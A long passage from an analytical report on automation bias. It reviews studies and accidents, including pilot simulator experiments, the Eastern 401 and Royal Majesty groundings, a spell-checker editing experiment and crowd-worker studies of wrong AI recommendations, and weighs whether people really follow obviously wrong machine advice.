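The clearest result is that the faulty software shifted students' attention from the dangerous drug to a safe one. Without alerts, students opened the reference for the dangerous drug in 47 percent of cases. With the software, which raised no alert about that drug, they did so in 15 percent. When the software gave a false alert about a safe drug, they opened that drug's reference in 49 percent of cases. This fits the attention account well and is direct evidence of something Skitka could only infer.

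### Too many tasks, or checks that are too hard?

The attention account was built largely on experiments in which people did several things at once, but the 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks too. The review compared multitasking and difficulty of checking as explanations for the bias. In the single tasks, the aid's output was typically hard to verify. On this view, a second task can lead to automation bias by making checking harder, but a long or technical check can do the same to someone who has nothing else to do.

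The prescribing experiment partly tests this. Some cases asked for three prescriptions and others for eight, with more symptoms and test results to consider. Students spent 20 percent of their time on the references in the longer cases, compared with 34 percent in the shorter ones, but they did not make more errors. Lyell, Magrabi, Raban and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, reported from the same experiment that neither the complexity of the case nor interruptions affected automation bias, contrary to what they had expected.

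Lyell and colleagues suggest that even the short cases may have been complex enough to produce the full effect. This is possible, but testing it would require a third, much simpler kind of case. The longer cases also added more checks without making each one harder, since each still meant opening a page about one drug. The experiment therefore tested the amount of checking more than the difficulty of any single check, and it was this difficulty that the review had proposed as the cause.

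In a separate analysis, students who missed the dangerous drugs (omission errors) had experienced a lower mental load than those who avoided these errors, so overload did not explain them either. The lower load suggests that these students had put in less effort. There was no such difference in load for commission errors.

### An objection to "over-reliance"

All of these explanations start from the idea that people rely on the machine too much. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object that words such as "over-reliance" and "complacency" name a cause when researchers have observed only that someone did worse with the computer than without it. "Complacency" also implies blame. Over-reliance as defined earlier describes only a pattern of behaviour and leaves the cause open, but many readers will take the word as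 an explanation.

Alberdi and colleagues draw their own evidence from breast cancer screening, where software marks suspicious areas on X-rays and a specialist decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. Some specialists, even some who said they distrusted the software, missed cancers with it that they would have caught without it. Alberdi and colleagues describe several ways this could happen, but their analysis covers only omission errors.

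False marks may use up time. A specialist who has to work out why the software marked a dozen harmless spots has less attention for the rest of the image, and may also dismiss a correct mark because it sits among obviously false ones. The specialist can then miss a cancer because of the computer without having followed it. People may also be saving effort on purpose. Alberdi and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon, who argue that operators often know an aid is imperfect and depend on it anyway to keep their attention free for other work.

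A specialist using the software may also require stronger evidence before recalling a patient. Without the software, a specialist who sees a faintly suspicious shadow might recall the patient to be safe. With it, the same specialist might let the patient go if the software doesn't mark the shadow. A screening programme can't recall everyone, so some adjustment like this is sensible when the software catches most cancers, even though some patients will go undiagnosed as a result. Skitka thought it "quite clear" that omission errors come from reduced vigilance. But this specialist was vigilant enough to see the shadow and then gave too much weight to the absence of a mark, so omission errors can also involve something close to discounting.

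The objection applies less directly to commission errors, because someone who presses the button named in a wrong directive has at least done what the machine recommended. But the student may not have looked at the conflicting evidence, may have looked without taking it in, may have preferred doing something to doing nothing, or may have thought the machine more likely to be right. Only the last is trust in the machine over the evidence, which is what people usually mean when they say that somebody accepted an obviously wrong answer.

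The remedy depends on why people make these errors. Alberdi and colleagues discuss a rule that users must record a provisional decision before they see the computer's marks. This could help specialists who would otherwise stop searching once they see no marks. But if the main problem is lack of time, the extra step could make it worse. Skitka's "Verify" prompt, which made no significant difference to her students' errors, may have had a similar weakness, because it could remind people to look at a gauge without making them take in the reading.

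## Airline pilots in simulators and in accident reports

Professional pilots in NASA simulators made the same kinds of error as Skitka's students, who had about an hour's experience of their equipment and little to lose by pressing the wrong button. Airline pilots might be expected to check more, because they train for years, rehearse emergencies in simulators and are responsible for their passengers' lives. It is harder to say whether the pilots trusted the machine too much, because they are also trained to act quickly on a warning.

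### Checklists on paper and on screen

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) put flight crews through a simulated emergency involving an engine shutdown. Some crews used a traditional paper checklist and others used one of two electronic versions. An electronic checklist can track the steps a crew has skipped, and some versions sense the aircraft's state and show whether a step is complete. That saves work, but a pilot who reads on the checklist that a valve is closed has less reason to look at the valve's own indicator.

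Aviation Today reports that 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75 percent of crews with auto-sensing equipment. It doesn't name the study, but it appears to be describing this one. The result is sometimes retold as the share who shut down the wrong engine, which is a different mistake. Shutting down an engine that could have kept running reduces the aircraft's power, while shutting down the healthy engine when the other is failing can leave it with none.

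Aviation Today gives the percentages but not the number of crews. The figures could come from groups of only four crews each, with one crew making the error in one group and three in the other. If the type of checklist made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about half the time with groups that small, about 13 percent of the time with eight crews in each group, and about 4 percent of the time with 12. Large groups are unlikely because professional crews and simulators are expensive. The threefold difference is a reason to suspect the electronic checklist, but 75 percent is not a reliable estimate of how often pilots make this error.

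The study also compared crews who performed the steps from memory with crews who read them from a checklist. Mosier and colleagues concluded that memorised steps, like the more automated checklists, discourage crews from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors. A memorised procedure involves no computer to defer to, but like an automated checklist, it lets the crew get from the first sign of trouble to the last step without stopping to ask what is wrong. Part of what looks like trust in a machine may therefore come from following a routine without interruption.

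Later evidence on electronic checklists is more favourable. *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* (Myers, 2016) cites an unpublished Boeing simulator study in which crews made 46 percent fewer errors with electronic checklists than with paper ones. Boeing makes these checklists, so the figure deserves some caution, but they address a real problem. American regulators identified improper use of checklists as a cause or contributing factor in 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990.

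The Boeing and 1992 results can both be right, because Boeing designed its checklist mainly to stop crews from skipping steps, losing their place or picking the wrong procedure. A checklist can ensure that a crew completes every step of an engine shutdown without helping them decide whether to shut the engine down.

### The false fire message

In the best-known pilot experiment, published by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues in 1998, pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft flew a simulator alone. According to Aviation Today, they flew between Los Angeles and San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers planted two kinds of failure. In the first, an automated system malfunctioned without alerting the pilot, who could then make an omission error. In the second, the system gave false information, most importantly a message that an engine was on fire.

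While preparing for the flights, the pilots had been reminded that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. None of the five confirmed the message, so the pilots could have caught the error, but nearly all of them shut the engine down.

In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Aviation Today presents this as a gap between what pilots say and what they do. But *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that pilots "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire, which the simulator had never shown, and gave them as the reason for shutting down the engine. Pilots who believed they had seen other signs could say, without contradicting themselves, that the message alone was not enough.

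Neither account gives the number of pilots with false memories, so false memories may explain most of the questionnaire answers or only a few. It is also unclear when the memories formed. Mosier thinks experience can lead pilots to see what they expect, because they know which signs normally accompany a fire. On that view, a pilot glanced at the panel and saw signs of a fire that were not there. Another pilot might never have looked at the panel and, when asked for reasons later, filled in what a competent pilot would have seen. Researchers can't tell which happened from an interview after the flight. Reichenbach and colleagues avoided some of the difficulty by stopping their simulation as soon as a student accepted the wrong diagnosis.

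The false memories are evidence against the idea that the pilots saw the contradiction and overruled it. A pilot who had read normal temperatures and decided to trust the fire message could reasonably have argued that an unnecessary shutdown is better than an unattended fire. The pilots Mosier describes instead justified the shutdown with evidence they thought they had seen. Some may have been saving face, but the simpler explanation is that they had not noticed any conflict.

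### Accountability and a second pilot

The 1998 experiment also tested whether pilots check more when they expect to answer for their performance. Making some pilots more accountable than others had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling more accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

Mosier later cited the second finding as a sign that accountability encourages more careful analysis, without mentioning the first. The first is the better test, because the researchers decided who would be accountable. The second came from an analysis made after the results were in, and feeling accountable could be either a cause or an effect of catching failures. Pilots who caught several failures may well have felt more responsible for the automation afterwards than pilots who caught none. Careful pilots may also feel more accountable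 in general, in which case an airline could select for the trait but might not be able to create it by telling pilots they are accountable.

Airliners carry two pilots, partly so that the second can catch the first one's mistakes. The NASA group therefore ran another study with professional two-person crews. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in these crews, and Mosier reports that the false memories of an engine fire recurred. No pilots flew alone in that study, so it can't show how many errors the second pilot prevented.

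The crew study also tested training about automation bias and prompts to verify the computer's messages. Neither had a detectable effect, although the training had helped students in Skitka's similar study. Professional pilots may have less to learn from a lecture on checking instruments, or the crew study may have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

Pilots respond to a conflict once they have found it. In a 2007 experiment that Mosier describes, she and four colleagues gave pilots problems to diagnose, sometimes with contradictory indicators. When the indicators conflicted, pilots took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. When they had to reach a diagnosis quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and were less accurate. These results fit a pilot who is short of time much better than one who sees that the gauges disagree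 with the computer and ignores it.

### Was shutting the engine down unreasonable?

A pilot who gets a fire warning is supposed to act fast. Airlines have pilots memorise the first steps of certain emergency procedures, and pilots practise carrying them out without reading anything. EASA (2013), the European aviation safety regulator, describes these "memory items" as actions too urgent for the crew to consult a checklist first, since a delay could lead to loss of control or serious damage to the aircraft.

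*Line pilot performance of memory items* suggests that the stress of an emergency may impair performance on infrequent tasks, such as shutting down an engine in flight, more than on common ones. Simulators reproduce only some of that stress, but pilots bring the habits of emergency training into the simulator.

Whether the shutdown was reasonable also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all fire messages are genuine, and that the other five indicators all look normal in 2 percent of real fires and 99 percent of false alarms. A pilot who finds all five normal should put the chance of a fire at about 2 percent. Shutting down the engine is still the better choice if leaving a real fire to burn would be more than about 50 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown, which is plausible for an aircraft that can fly safely to a nearby airport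 on its remaining engines.

By the same numbers, a pilot who has not yet looked at the other indicators faces an even chance of a fire. Checking the panel for a few seconds would lower that to one in fifty or raise it to near certainty. So a pilot could defend shutting down the engine, but could less easily defend not checking first. The pilots themselves set a stricter standard in the questionnaire, where they said the engine should be left running unless there were further signs of fire.

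Like the student flights, the experiment didn't measure how often people make commission errors without an automated aid. Nearly all the pilots carried out the shutdown, but they might have done the same if the warning hadn't come from a computer.

Crews have shut down healthy engines without a misleading message to prompt them. In January 1989 the pilots of a British Midland Boeing 737 felt heavy vibration and smelled burning after a fault in the left engine, but they shut down the right engine, which was working normally. The left engine later failed during the approach to East Midlands Airport, and 47 people died. By 2017 the Aviation Safety Network's accident database had listed 17 incidents in which pilots shut down the wrong engine. This kind of error predates the computers now blamed for it, and some of it would remain without them.

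### Eastern 401

Writers on automation probably cite the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 more often than any other accident. On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. The crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and set the autopilot to hold that height over the Everglades while they dealt with the light. Some minutes later the aircraft flew into the swamp. About 100 of the 176 people on board died.

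MITRE, an American research organisation, reports in a list of accidents involving automation that "a light force on the control wheel" disengaged the altitude hold and that the crew did not hear the altitude alert. The autopilot went on flying the aircraft in a different mode, although retellings sometimes say that someone knocked it off. In that mode it kept the nose where the last push on the wheel had left it, which was pointing very slightly down. The autopilot did not select the descent, and it gave the crew no advice.

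The crew could have seen the descent on their altimeters at any point. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the final four minutes. A chime sounded when the aircraft had dropped 250 feet, but nobody on the cockpit recording reacted to it. It was dark outside, and no lights on the ground showed how low they were. The NTSB also found that the two pilots' sides of the autopilot system disengaged at different forces, so the first officer's panel may have gone on wrongly showing that the altitude hold was engaged.

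The crew made an omission error by failing to notice that a system had dropped out, although the chime had given some warning. Nobody in the cockpit accepted a wrong choice from a machine. The first officer noticed a problem a few seconds before impact and immediately remarked that something had happened to the altitude, but there was no time to recover.

The crew were also busy checking a machine when they crashed. Because a landing gear bulb was unlit, the captain had sent the flight engineer below the cockpit floor to look at the nose wheel directly. The wheel was down, and the bulbs had burned out. If "blind trust in machines" means accepting whatever an indicator shows, this crew did the opposite with the landing gear, and checking it took up the attention they needed for the altimeters. The case fits the attention account much better than the popular claim.

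Some of the other accidents on MITRE's list follow a similar pattern. On a China Airlines Boeing 747 in 1985, one engine lost power and the autopilot compensated, hiding the growing problem until it reached the limit of its control. When the captain disengaged it, the aircraft went into an extreme attitude. The case of a Delta crew who landed short of the runway at Boston in 1973 is closer to one of wrong advice, because the flight director, an instrument that shows pilots where to steer, was giving them questionable information. But MITRE describes that crew as preoccupied with the information, which doesn't sound like unthinking acceptance.

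### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with more than 1,500 people on board. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed and heading but doesn't account for sideways drift from wind and current. The autopilot steered by these estimates for more than a day. About 34 hours after departure, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, some 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt.

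The receiver had announced the change, but not very effectively, with a brief series of chirps followed by small letters showing that it was in dead-reckoning mode and had no satellite solution. The autopilot did not detect the change and raised no alarm. According to the NTSB's report, none of the officers on successive watches noticed the letters. Up to this point the accident resembles Eastern 401, because in both cases a system had dropped out and the people in charge had missed it.

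The officers did check their position, however, by plotting it every hour, which makes this case more instructive than the Everglades crash. But they took the position from the GPS receiver, and the electronic chart display they could compare it with used the same receiver, so the two agreed. A separate radio navigation system on the bridge, Loran-C, was working and would have shown that the ship was drifting off its track. The officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed, and they had no reason to consult it because they did not know that the GPS had failed.

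Mosier argues that pilots of highly automated aircraft should mainly check whether their displays are consistent, and should be able to trust them if they are. Mosier adds that pilots must also combine the displays with what they can see outside. The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* shows why that is necessary, because the ship's displays were consistent and wrong. Two displays provide separate evidence only if they get their information from different sources.

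The officers did receive evidence from outside the bridge in the last hours. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar about where and when he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but it was a different buoy, which marked a wreck. This resembles the pilots' false memories, except that the chief officer misidentified a real object. The second officer, who took over the watch, did not see the next buoy but told the captain that the ship had passed it. When lookouts later reported lights that should not have been there, and then blue and white water ahead, the second officer took no action.

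The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge system as a cause, along with poor training by the cruise line, weaknesses in the system's design and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. In the final hours, he kept to the course even though a missing buoy and unexpected lights contradicted the GPS position. This is the closest either accident comes to someone following a machine despite contrary evidence.

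Even so, he may not have seen this as a conflict between the machine and the evidence. A buoy can fail to show up on radar, and a lookout can misjudge a light. The GPS had been accurate on many earlier voyages, and each sign alone was easier to explain away than a navigation error of 17 miles. The signs were much stronger together, but connecting them requires someone to suspect a common cause. Reporting a buoy he had not seen is harder to excuse. It suggests that he was certain of the ship's position, and it deprived the captain of a chance to question that position.

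### The crews who caught the fault

Accident reports describe single events in detail, but they don't show how often other crews faced the same fault and dealt with it. Suppose 200 crews lose their altitude hold in a year and 199 of them notice. On another type of aircraft, two crews lose it and one notices. Each type produces one crash and one report, and the reports could look almost the same, although the first group of crews was far more vigilant. To estimate how often people miss such a failure, investigators would need to know about the flights that landed safely, which usually nobody has a reason to investigate.

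After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, investigators looked for earlier cases of the same initial fault, in which ice on the sensors made the airspeed readings unreliable. At least 13 other crews of Airbus A330s and A340s, from five airlines, had experienced it and survived. Four of those crews had not recognised what was happening, two had taken it for a different problem, and none had connected it with the correct response. Comparing the crash with these cases showed that confusion like the Flight 447 crew's was common but rarely led to a crash.

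Reports that pilots file about their own incidents have the opposite weakness, because a pilot can report a fault only after noticing it. Mosier cites an encouraging analysis of such reports from 2004, in which pilots dealing with equipment problems tended to check and cross-check their indicators before settling on a diagnosis. But crews who missed a harmless failure would have had nothing to report, and those who missed one that did serious harm are more likely to appear in an accident report.

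## The spell-checker experiment

Most of the evidence on spell-checkers comes from a single experiment, which Galletta, Durcikova, Everard and Jones published in 2005 as *Does Spell-Checking Software Need a Warning Label?* They tested the spelling and grammar checker in Microsoft Word, which underlines suspicious words and suggests replacements but leaves the decision to the writer. They could compare how similar people handled the same letter with the checker on and off. Accident investigators can rarely make such a comparison, because they seldom know how other crews coped with the same fault.

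### Fifteen test items in a business letter

Sixty-five students at an American university, 33 undergraduates and 32 graduates, edited a business letter in Word. The checker was on for 37 of them and off for 28. The letter contained 15 test items, five of each kind:

- errors that Word flagged
- correct phrases that Word flagged as errors (false alarms)
- errors that Word did not flag

The researchers counted how many items of each kind were wrong when the student finished, so zero was a perfect score. Students made an omission error when they left an unflagged error in the letter, and a commission error when they changed a correct phrase because Word had flagged it.

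One of the unflagged errors was in the sentence "Go ahead with the complete role-out". The writer meant "roll", but Word did not flag "role" because it is also a word. Galletta and colleagues illustrate the effect of a false alarm with the sentence "Multiple regression was run". Multiple regression is a statistical method, but Word underlines "regression" and suggests "regressions". If the user accepts, Word underlines "was" and suggests "were". The result, "Multiple regressions were run", is grammatical but reports several analyses instead of one, and Word no longer underlines anything in it.

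The researchers also obtained the students' verbal scores on university admission tests and divided the students at the median. Below, "strong readers" means the students who scored above the median, and "weaker readers" means the rest.

### How the checker changed the results

Galletta and colleagues show the group averages in charts and describe them mostly in words. Compared with similar students who had the checker off, those who had it on did as follows:

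| Test items | Strong readers | Weaker readers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that Word flagged | Left fewer | Improved more, and drew level with the strong readers |
| False alarms | Spoiled more correct phrases | Spoiled more correct phrases |
| Errors that Word missed | Left about twice as many, and lost their lead | Lost less, but had started further behind |

The checker helped everyone catch the errors it flagged. It helped the weaker readers most because they had missed more of these errors on their own.

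Verbal ability made no significant difference to whether people fell for the false alarms. This surprised the researchers, who had expected only the weaker readers to do so. Strong and weaker readers did about equally well on the phrases that triggered false alarms when the checker was off, and both did far worse when it was on. Graduates were as susceptible as undergraduates.

Unlike Skitka's results on commission errors, these results have an unaided baseline, because editors can spoil a correct phrase even with the checker off. They may be wrong about the grammar or want to improve the style. The group without the checker shows how often that happened, so the flags can account for the difference between the two groups.

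For the errors that Word missed, the checker's effect depended on how well people read. Strong readers without the checker left the fewest of these errors. With it, they left nearly twice as many and did no better than the weaker readers. Galletta and colleagues conclude that strong readers rely too much on the software and behave "as if they are lazy".

But the strong readers may have relied on the checker no more than the weaker readers did. They could find more errors on their own, so equal reliance would still increase their misses more. Someone who doesn't know the difference between "role-out" and "roll-out" will miss the error whether the checker is on or off. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that strong readers find three of the five unflagged errors without the checker and weaker readers find one. If the checker leads both groups to search a third as carefully, strong readers will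 find one error and weaker readers a third of one on average. The strong readers then miss four errors instead of two, and their lead over the weaker readers shrinks from two errors to two-thirds of one, which a study of this size could fail to detect.

The checker's overall effect on the letter depends on the mix of test items, which the researchers chose. The checker failed on ten of the 15 items, compared with 12 of the 100 events in Skitka's flights. A letter with 20 ordinary typing errors and one "role-out" would almost certainly have come out better with the checker on. The mix was less artificial for grammar. Galletta and colleagues cite an analysis in which Word 2003 detected only six of the 20 most common grammar errors and suggested a wrong correction for two of those six.

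### The press figures of 2003

The experiment was already well known by the time it appeared in print, because newspapers and broadcasters had covered an early version in 2003. CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness* gave the average number of errors for 33 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh:

| | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Strong readers | 5 | 16 |
| Weaker readers | 12.3 | 17 |

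The published study also had 33 undergraduates, so these are very probably the same students, before the researchers added the graduates. The scoring must have been different, however, because the published version had 15 test items, allowing at most 15 errors, and both earlier averages with the checker on are higher than that. The earlier count may have included other mistakes in the letter, or counted two errors where one bad correction led to another.

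In both versions, the strong readers lost their lead. But the press figures combine all kinds of error in one total, so they don't show how the checker helped with the errors it flagged. CBS News mentions that benefit but gives no figures for it. The press figures also come from just 33 students in four groups, or about eight per group, and even the published study had only about 16 per group. A tripling of errors among eight or so strong readers is striking, but another eight could easily have given a different figure.

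The students had a reason to try, because they believed their course credit depended on how well they did. In the end, everyone received the same credit.

### Were the suggestions obviously wrong?

The false alarms from Word that the paper and the press quote all concern grammar. The quoted errors that Word missed are mostly real words in the wrong place, such as "Web sight" and "please fined attached". The known spelling mistakes were therefore omission errors, which students made because Word suggested nothing. As far as the examples show, the wrong suggestions that students accepted were about grammar, where educated people are often less sure of themselves. People who cite this experiment often imagine a writer accepting an absurd spelling from the computer, but none of the published examples shows this.

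Some of the false alarms were easier to reject than others. The letter recommended a man called Michael Bales and continued, "Bales has proven himself in similar rolls." Word apparently took "Bales" for a plural and suggested changing "has" to "have". Students could tell this was wrong because the previous sentence gives the man's first name and "himself" refers to one person. Most native speakers would probably reject "Bales have proven himself" if they read it aloud. If many students accepted the change, it would be a good example of the popular claim, but the published results combine all five false alarms in one score and don't show how many students accepted this one.

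In another example, from the student newspaper The Daily Northwestern, Word suggested changing "managers" to "manager's" in a question about what decision "the organization's managers" should make. The suggestion is wrong, but many people hesitate over apostrophes, especially when the word before has a correct one. The "regression" example is harder still, because an editor who had not done the analysis and did not know the name of the method could not tell from the sentence alone whether there had been one regression or several.

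Nobody asked the students whether they had noticed that a suggestion was wrong, so the experiment can't separate noticed conflicts from unnoticed ones. Students who changed an underlined word had at least looked at it, but they may not have read the rest of the sentence. Or they may have read it, thought it sounded right, and decided that Word was more likely to be right about the rule than they were. In that case they noticed the disagreement but accepted the change because they doubted their grammar, not despite knowing the answer.

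Galletta blamed trust, telling CBS News, "It's not a software problem, it's a behavior problem." He gave The Daily Northwestern four causes: people are in a hurry, they are overconfident, they make mistakes, and the software isn't perfect. Only overconfidence resembles trusting the machine too much, and a student in a hurry might accept a colleague's corrections just as readily. Alberdi and colleagues' objection to words like "over-reliance" applies here too, because the researchers observed how students edited the letter and inferred the trust.

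A preference for action, like the one in Skitka's written scenarios, could also explain part of the result. The students' job was to improve a letter, and the flags only recommended changes. An editor looking for mistakes also expects to find some.

The sentence about Bales also contains an error that Word missed: "rolls" should be "roles". A student who dealt with the flag on "has" may have felt that the sentence was now checked and moved on. This is only a guess, because Galletta and colleagues did not record where students looked, but it would explain how strong readers missed errors they could have caught on their own. The prescribing software that Lyell and colleagues tested shifted attention in a similar way.

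### Later experiments with spell-checkers and autocorrect

A later experiment partly supports these findings. In *But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled* (2017), 64 college students, working with or without a spell-checker, corrected the spelling in someone else's story and wrote one of their own. On the correction task, the checker helped poor spellers more than good ones, much as Word had helped weaker readers most with the errors it flagged. When students wrote their own stories, the checker reduced spelling errors for everyone but did not reduce homophone errors, such as writing "witch" for "which".

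The homophone result is weaker than Galletta's because it shows only that the checker didn't help with errors it couldn't detect. Galletta and colleagues found that strong readers caught fewer of those errors with the checker than without it. The two studies also differ on who is at risk. In the later study, poor spellers were more likely than good spellers to say they put less effort into spelling when they had a checker. The findings are compatible, since poor spellers may relax more while strong readers lose more by relaxing, but self-reported effort is a rough measure.

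Fleming (2019), in *Tools That Teach Too*, compared spell-check with autocorrect. In the first of five experiments, 18 students copied three short passages into Word and corrected the 27 misspelled words in them. Every student with autocorrect left at least two errors, while most students with spell-check left none. This fits the idea that people do better when the software shows them where to look and lets them choose. However, Fleming counted misspellings and wrongly substituted words together, so the scores don't show how many errors autocorrect missed and how many it introduced.

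Fleming mainly wanted to know whether these tools make people worse at spelling afterwards, and the results suggest that they don't, at least in the short run. In the third experiment, 56 people recruited online corrected 60 difficult words from a spelling contest for older adults in three rounds. Everyone worked unaided in the first and last rounds. In the second, one group used spell-check, another used autocorrect and a third had no tool. After adjusting for first-round scores, the spell-check group got about 124 percent more words right in the last round than the group that never had a tool, and the autocorrect group got about 82 percent more. The difference between the two tools was not significant.

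People probably learned from seeing the correct spellings, not from anything special about the software. In Fleming's fifth experiment, people who copied passages that were already correct learned about as much as those who used ordinary spell-check or autocorrect. People who used a modified spell-checker, which showed the right spelling but made them edit the misspelled word themselves, learned more than those who copied.

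These experiments don't test Galletta's result on false alarms, because Fleming didn't plant them and chose misspellings for which the software would offer the right word. Later researchers have planted wrong suggestions in other settings, including writing help from language models.

People who notice a tool's false alarms may come to distrust it. *Automatic Correction of Human Translations* (2022) reports that five reviewers using a tool for correcting human translations said it was hard to trust once they had seen it make wrong suggestions or overlook errors. One explained that checking the suggestions took longer as a result, and that they still had to read the whole sentence to catch what the tool had missed. This fits the finding by Manzey and colleagues that people check an aid more carefully after seeing it fail. Half of the planted flags in Galletta's letter were wrong, so the students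 had plenty of chances to become suspicious, but a student who accepted "manager's" without noticing the mistake would have had no reason to trust the spell-checker less.

### How the study is retold

Descriptions of the experiment often misreport what the students did. WORLD's *Bouncing spell check* called the group without the checker "pen-and-paper types", but they used Word too, with the checker off. CBS News wrote that, among students using the software, those with higher test scores made far more errors, but in its own figures they made slightly fewer, 16 against 17. Higher scorers did have a far larger increase in errors with the software, from 5 to 16.

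In the experiment by Galletta and colleagues, every student edited the same prepared letter. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) says instead that the students had to "write" with or without a grammar checker, and *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that those who used one had poorer grammar "in essays". Both papers call the software a grammar checker, which describes the false alarms better than "spell-checker" does. They also say that students often accepted incorrect suggestions, which is vague but fair. Neither mentions the errors that the checker helped students correct.

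The weaker readers were university students with verbal scores in the lower half of the sample. Among the undergraduates, the median score was 570 and the lowest was 460, out of 800. Rodriguez and Diaz describe the weaker readers as people with less experience in a language, which could be read as meaning foreign learners.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how people and institutions adapt to AI systems, contains a more serious misreading. It cites Galletta and colleagues as finding that a spell-checker "reduced attention to spelling during composition", and that users deferred to the software instead of developing or maintaining accurate spelling. But the students in the experiment did not compose any text, and the researchers did not measure their attention or test their spelling afterwards to see whether it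 had got worse.

Galletta's result comes from editing, so it could overstate or understate what happens when people write their own letters. Writers know what they meant to say, so they can reject "regressions" if they ran only one analysis. An editor has to work out the meaning from the page, but is reading specifically to find mistakes, while a writer in mid-sentence is not.

Trivedi and colleagues use the study as evidence that people lose skills when they rely on automation. The study in which poor spellers reported making less effort with a checker would have been more relevant, since it did include a writing task. Fleming's experiments test the loss of skill more directly, and they found that people who had used the software spelled better afterwards than people who had gone without it.

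## Wrong advice to people who can do the task unaided

The students who edited Galletta's letter may have made mistakes because English grammar is hard. Testing directly whether people accept obviously wrong choices from machines requires easier items. Social psychologists built such a test in the 1950s, using wrong answers from other people. Liel and Zalmanson adapted it to advice from artificial intelligence in the 2020 paper mentioned at the start of this report.

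### From Asch's lines to simple images

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. But each volunteer in the experiment sat in a group whose other members all secretly worked for Asch. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes 18 trials, in 12 of which the others all gave the same wrong answer. The volunteers went along with them about a third of the time, though about a quarter never did.

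The volunteers almost certainly noticed the conflict, because they heard the wrong answers spoken aloud. Those who never gave in often explained unprompted why they disagreed. Those who gave in tended to blame their own eyesight or mental abilities, according to *Asch Meets HRI* (2023), a paper on conformity to groups of robots. *Asch Meets HRI* also notes that Asch tested only young white male students and that some later replications failed.

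Psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming. Under informational influence, people treat the answers of others as evidence and conclude that they are probably mistaken. Under normative influence, they go along because disagreeing is uncomfortable or has bad consequences, whatever they privately believe. A computer could plausibly have informational influence, but normative influence is more surprising because a computer can't think less of anyone for disagreeing.

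For *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) ran four studies with 1,445 crowd-workers, who earn small sums for short online jobs. The workers classified images, a task they could do perfectly without help, and received some wrong recommendations that appeared to come from an AI. Substantial percentages of them followed the wrong recommendations.

*Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), an earlier version of the research, covered three studies with 1,085 people. Workers followed wrong recommendations on 8.8 to 26.5 percent of tasks. Since workers made no errors unaided, nearly all of these errors must have come from the advice. Skitka had no such baseline for commission errors, so this is the best evidence so far that some people accept obviously wrong choices from machines. But workers still rejected the wrong advice on 73.5 to 91.2 percent of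 tasks.

The range of 8.8 to 26.5 percent is a share of tasks, so it doesn't show how many people followed wrong advice. Suppose 100 workers each receive ten wrong recommendations and follow 20 percent of them overall. Twenty workers may have followed all ten while the other 80 followed none, or every worker may have followed two. In the first case, an employer has a small group of workers who copy whatever the AI recommends, and in the second, everyone follows a wrong recommendation occasionally.

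Larger percentages from other experiments are not necessarily stronger evidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot arguing only for wrong answers persuaded people 48 percent of the time when they got no feedback. But on their own, people answered only 47 percent of those questions correctly, which is no better than guessing between the two options.

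### Did the workers see that the advice was wrong?

A worker who accepts a wrong label for an easy image may not have looked at the image properly. Crowd-workers often earn more by working faster, and copying a recommendation is quicker than checking it. The perfect unaided score doesn't rule out this kind of inattention, because people without a recommendation have to look at the image to answer.

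Liel and Zalmanson measured how uncomfortable workers felt about disagreeing with the AI, and this discomfort statistically accounted for part of the overreliance. This suggests that some workers noticed the conflict and gave in, as Asch's volunteers did, because a worker who never compared the recommendation with the image would have had no disagreement to feel uncomfortable about. It is weaker evidence than a record of what each worker saw, because people can report discomfort about disagreeing in general without having noticed a particular mistake. Workers who had followed the AI may also have exaggerated their discomfort to explain why they had followed it.

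The discomfort may also have had a practical basis. On many crowd-work platforms, employers can refuse to pay for work they consider wrong, and refusals can hurt a worker's chances of getting more jobs. A worker who sees the AI's label next to an image might reasonably suspect that the employer will treat it as the correct answer. The worker would then follow the label to get paid, rather than out of trust in the machine's judgement. This is compatible with Liel and Zalmanson's account, which attributes the pressure to the legitimacy that algorithms have in social and work settings. But if payment is the main reason, workers should follow wrong labels less often when the employer guarantees payment, and people using an AI for their own purposes should follow them much less often.

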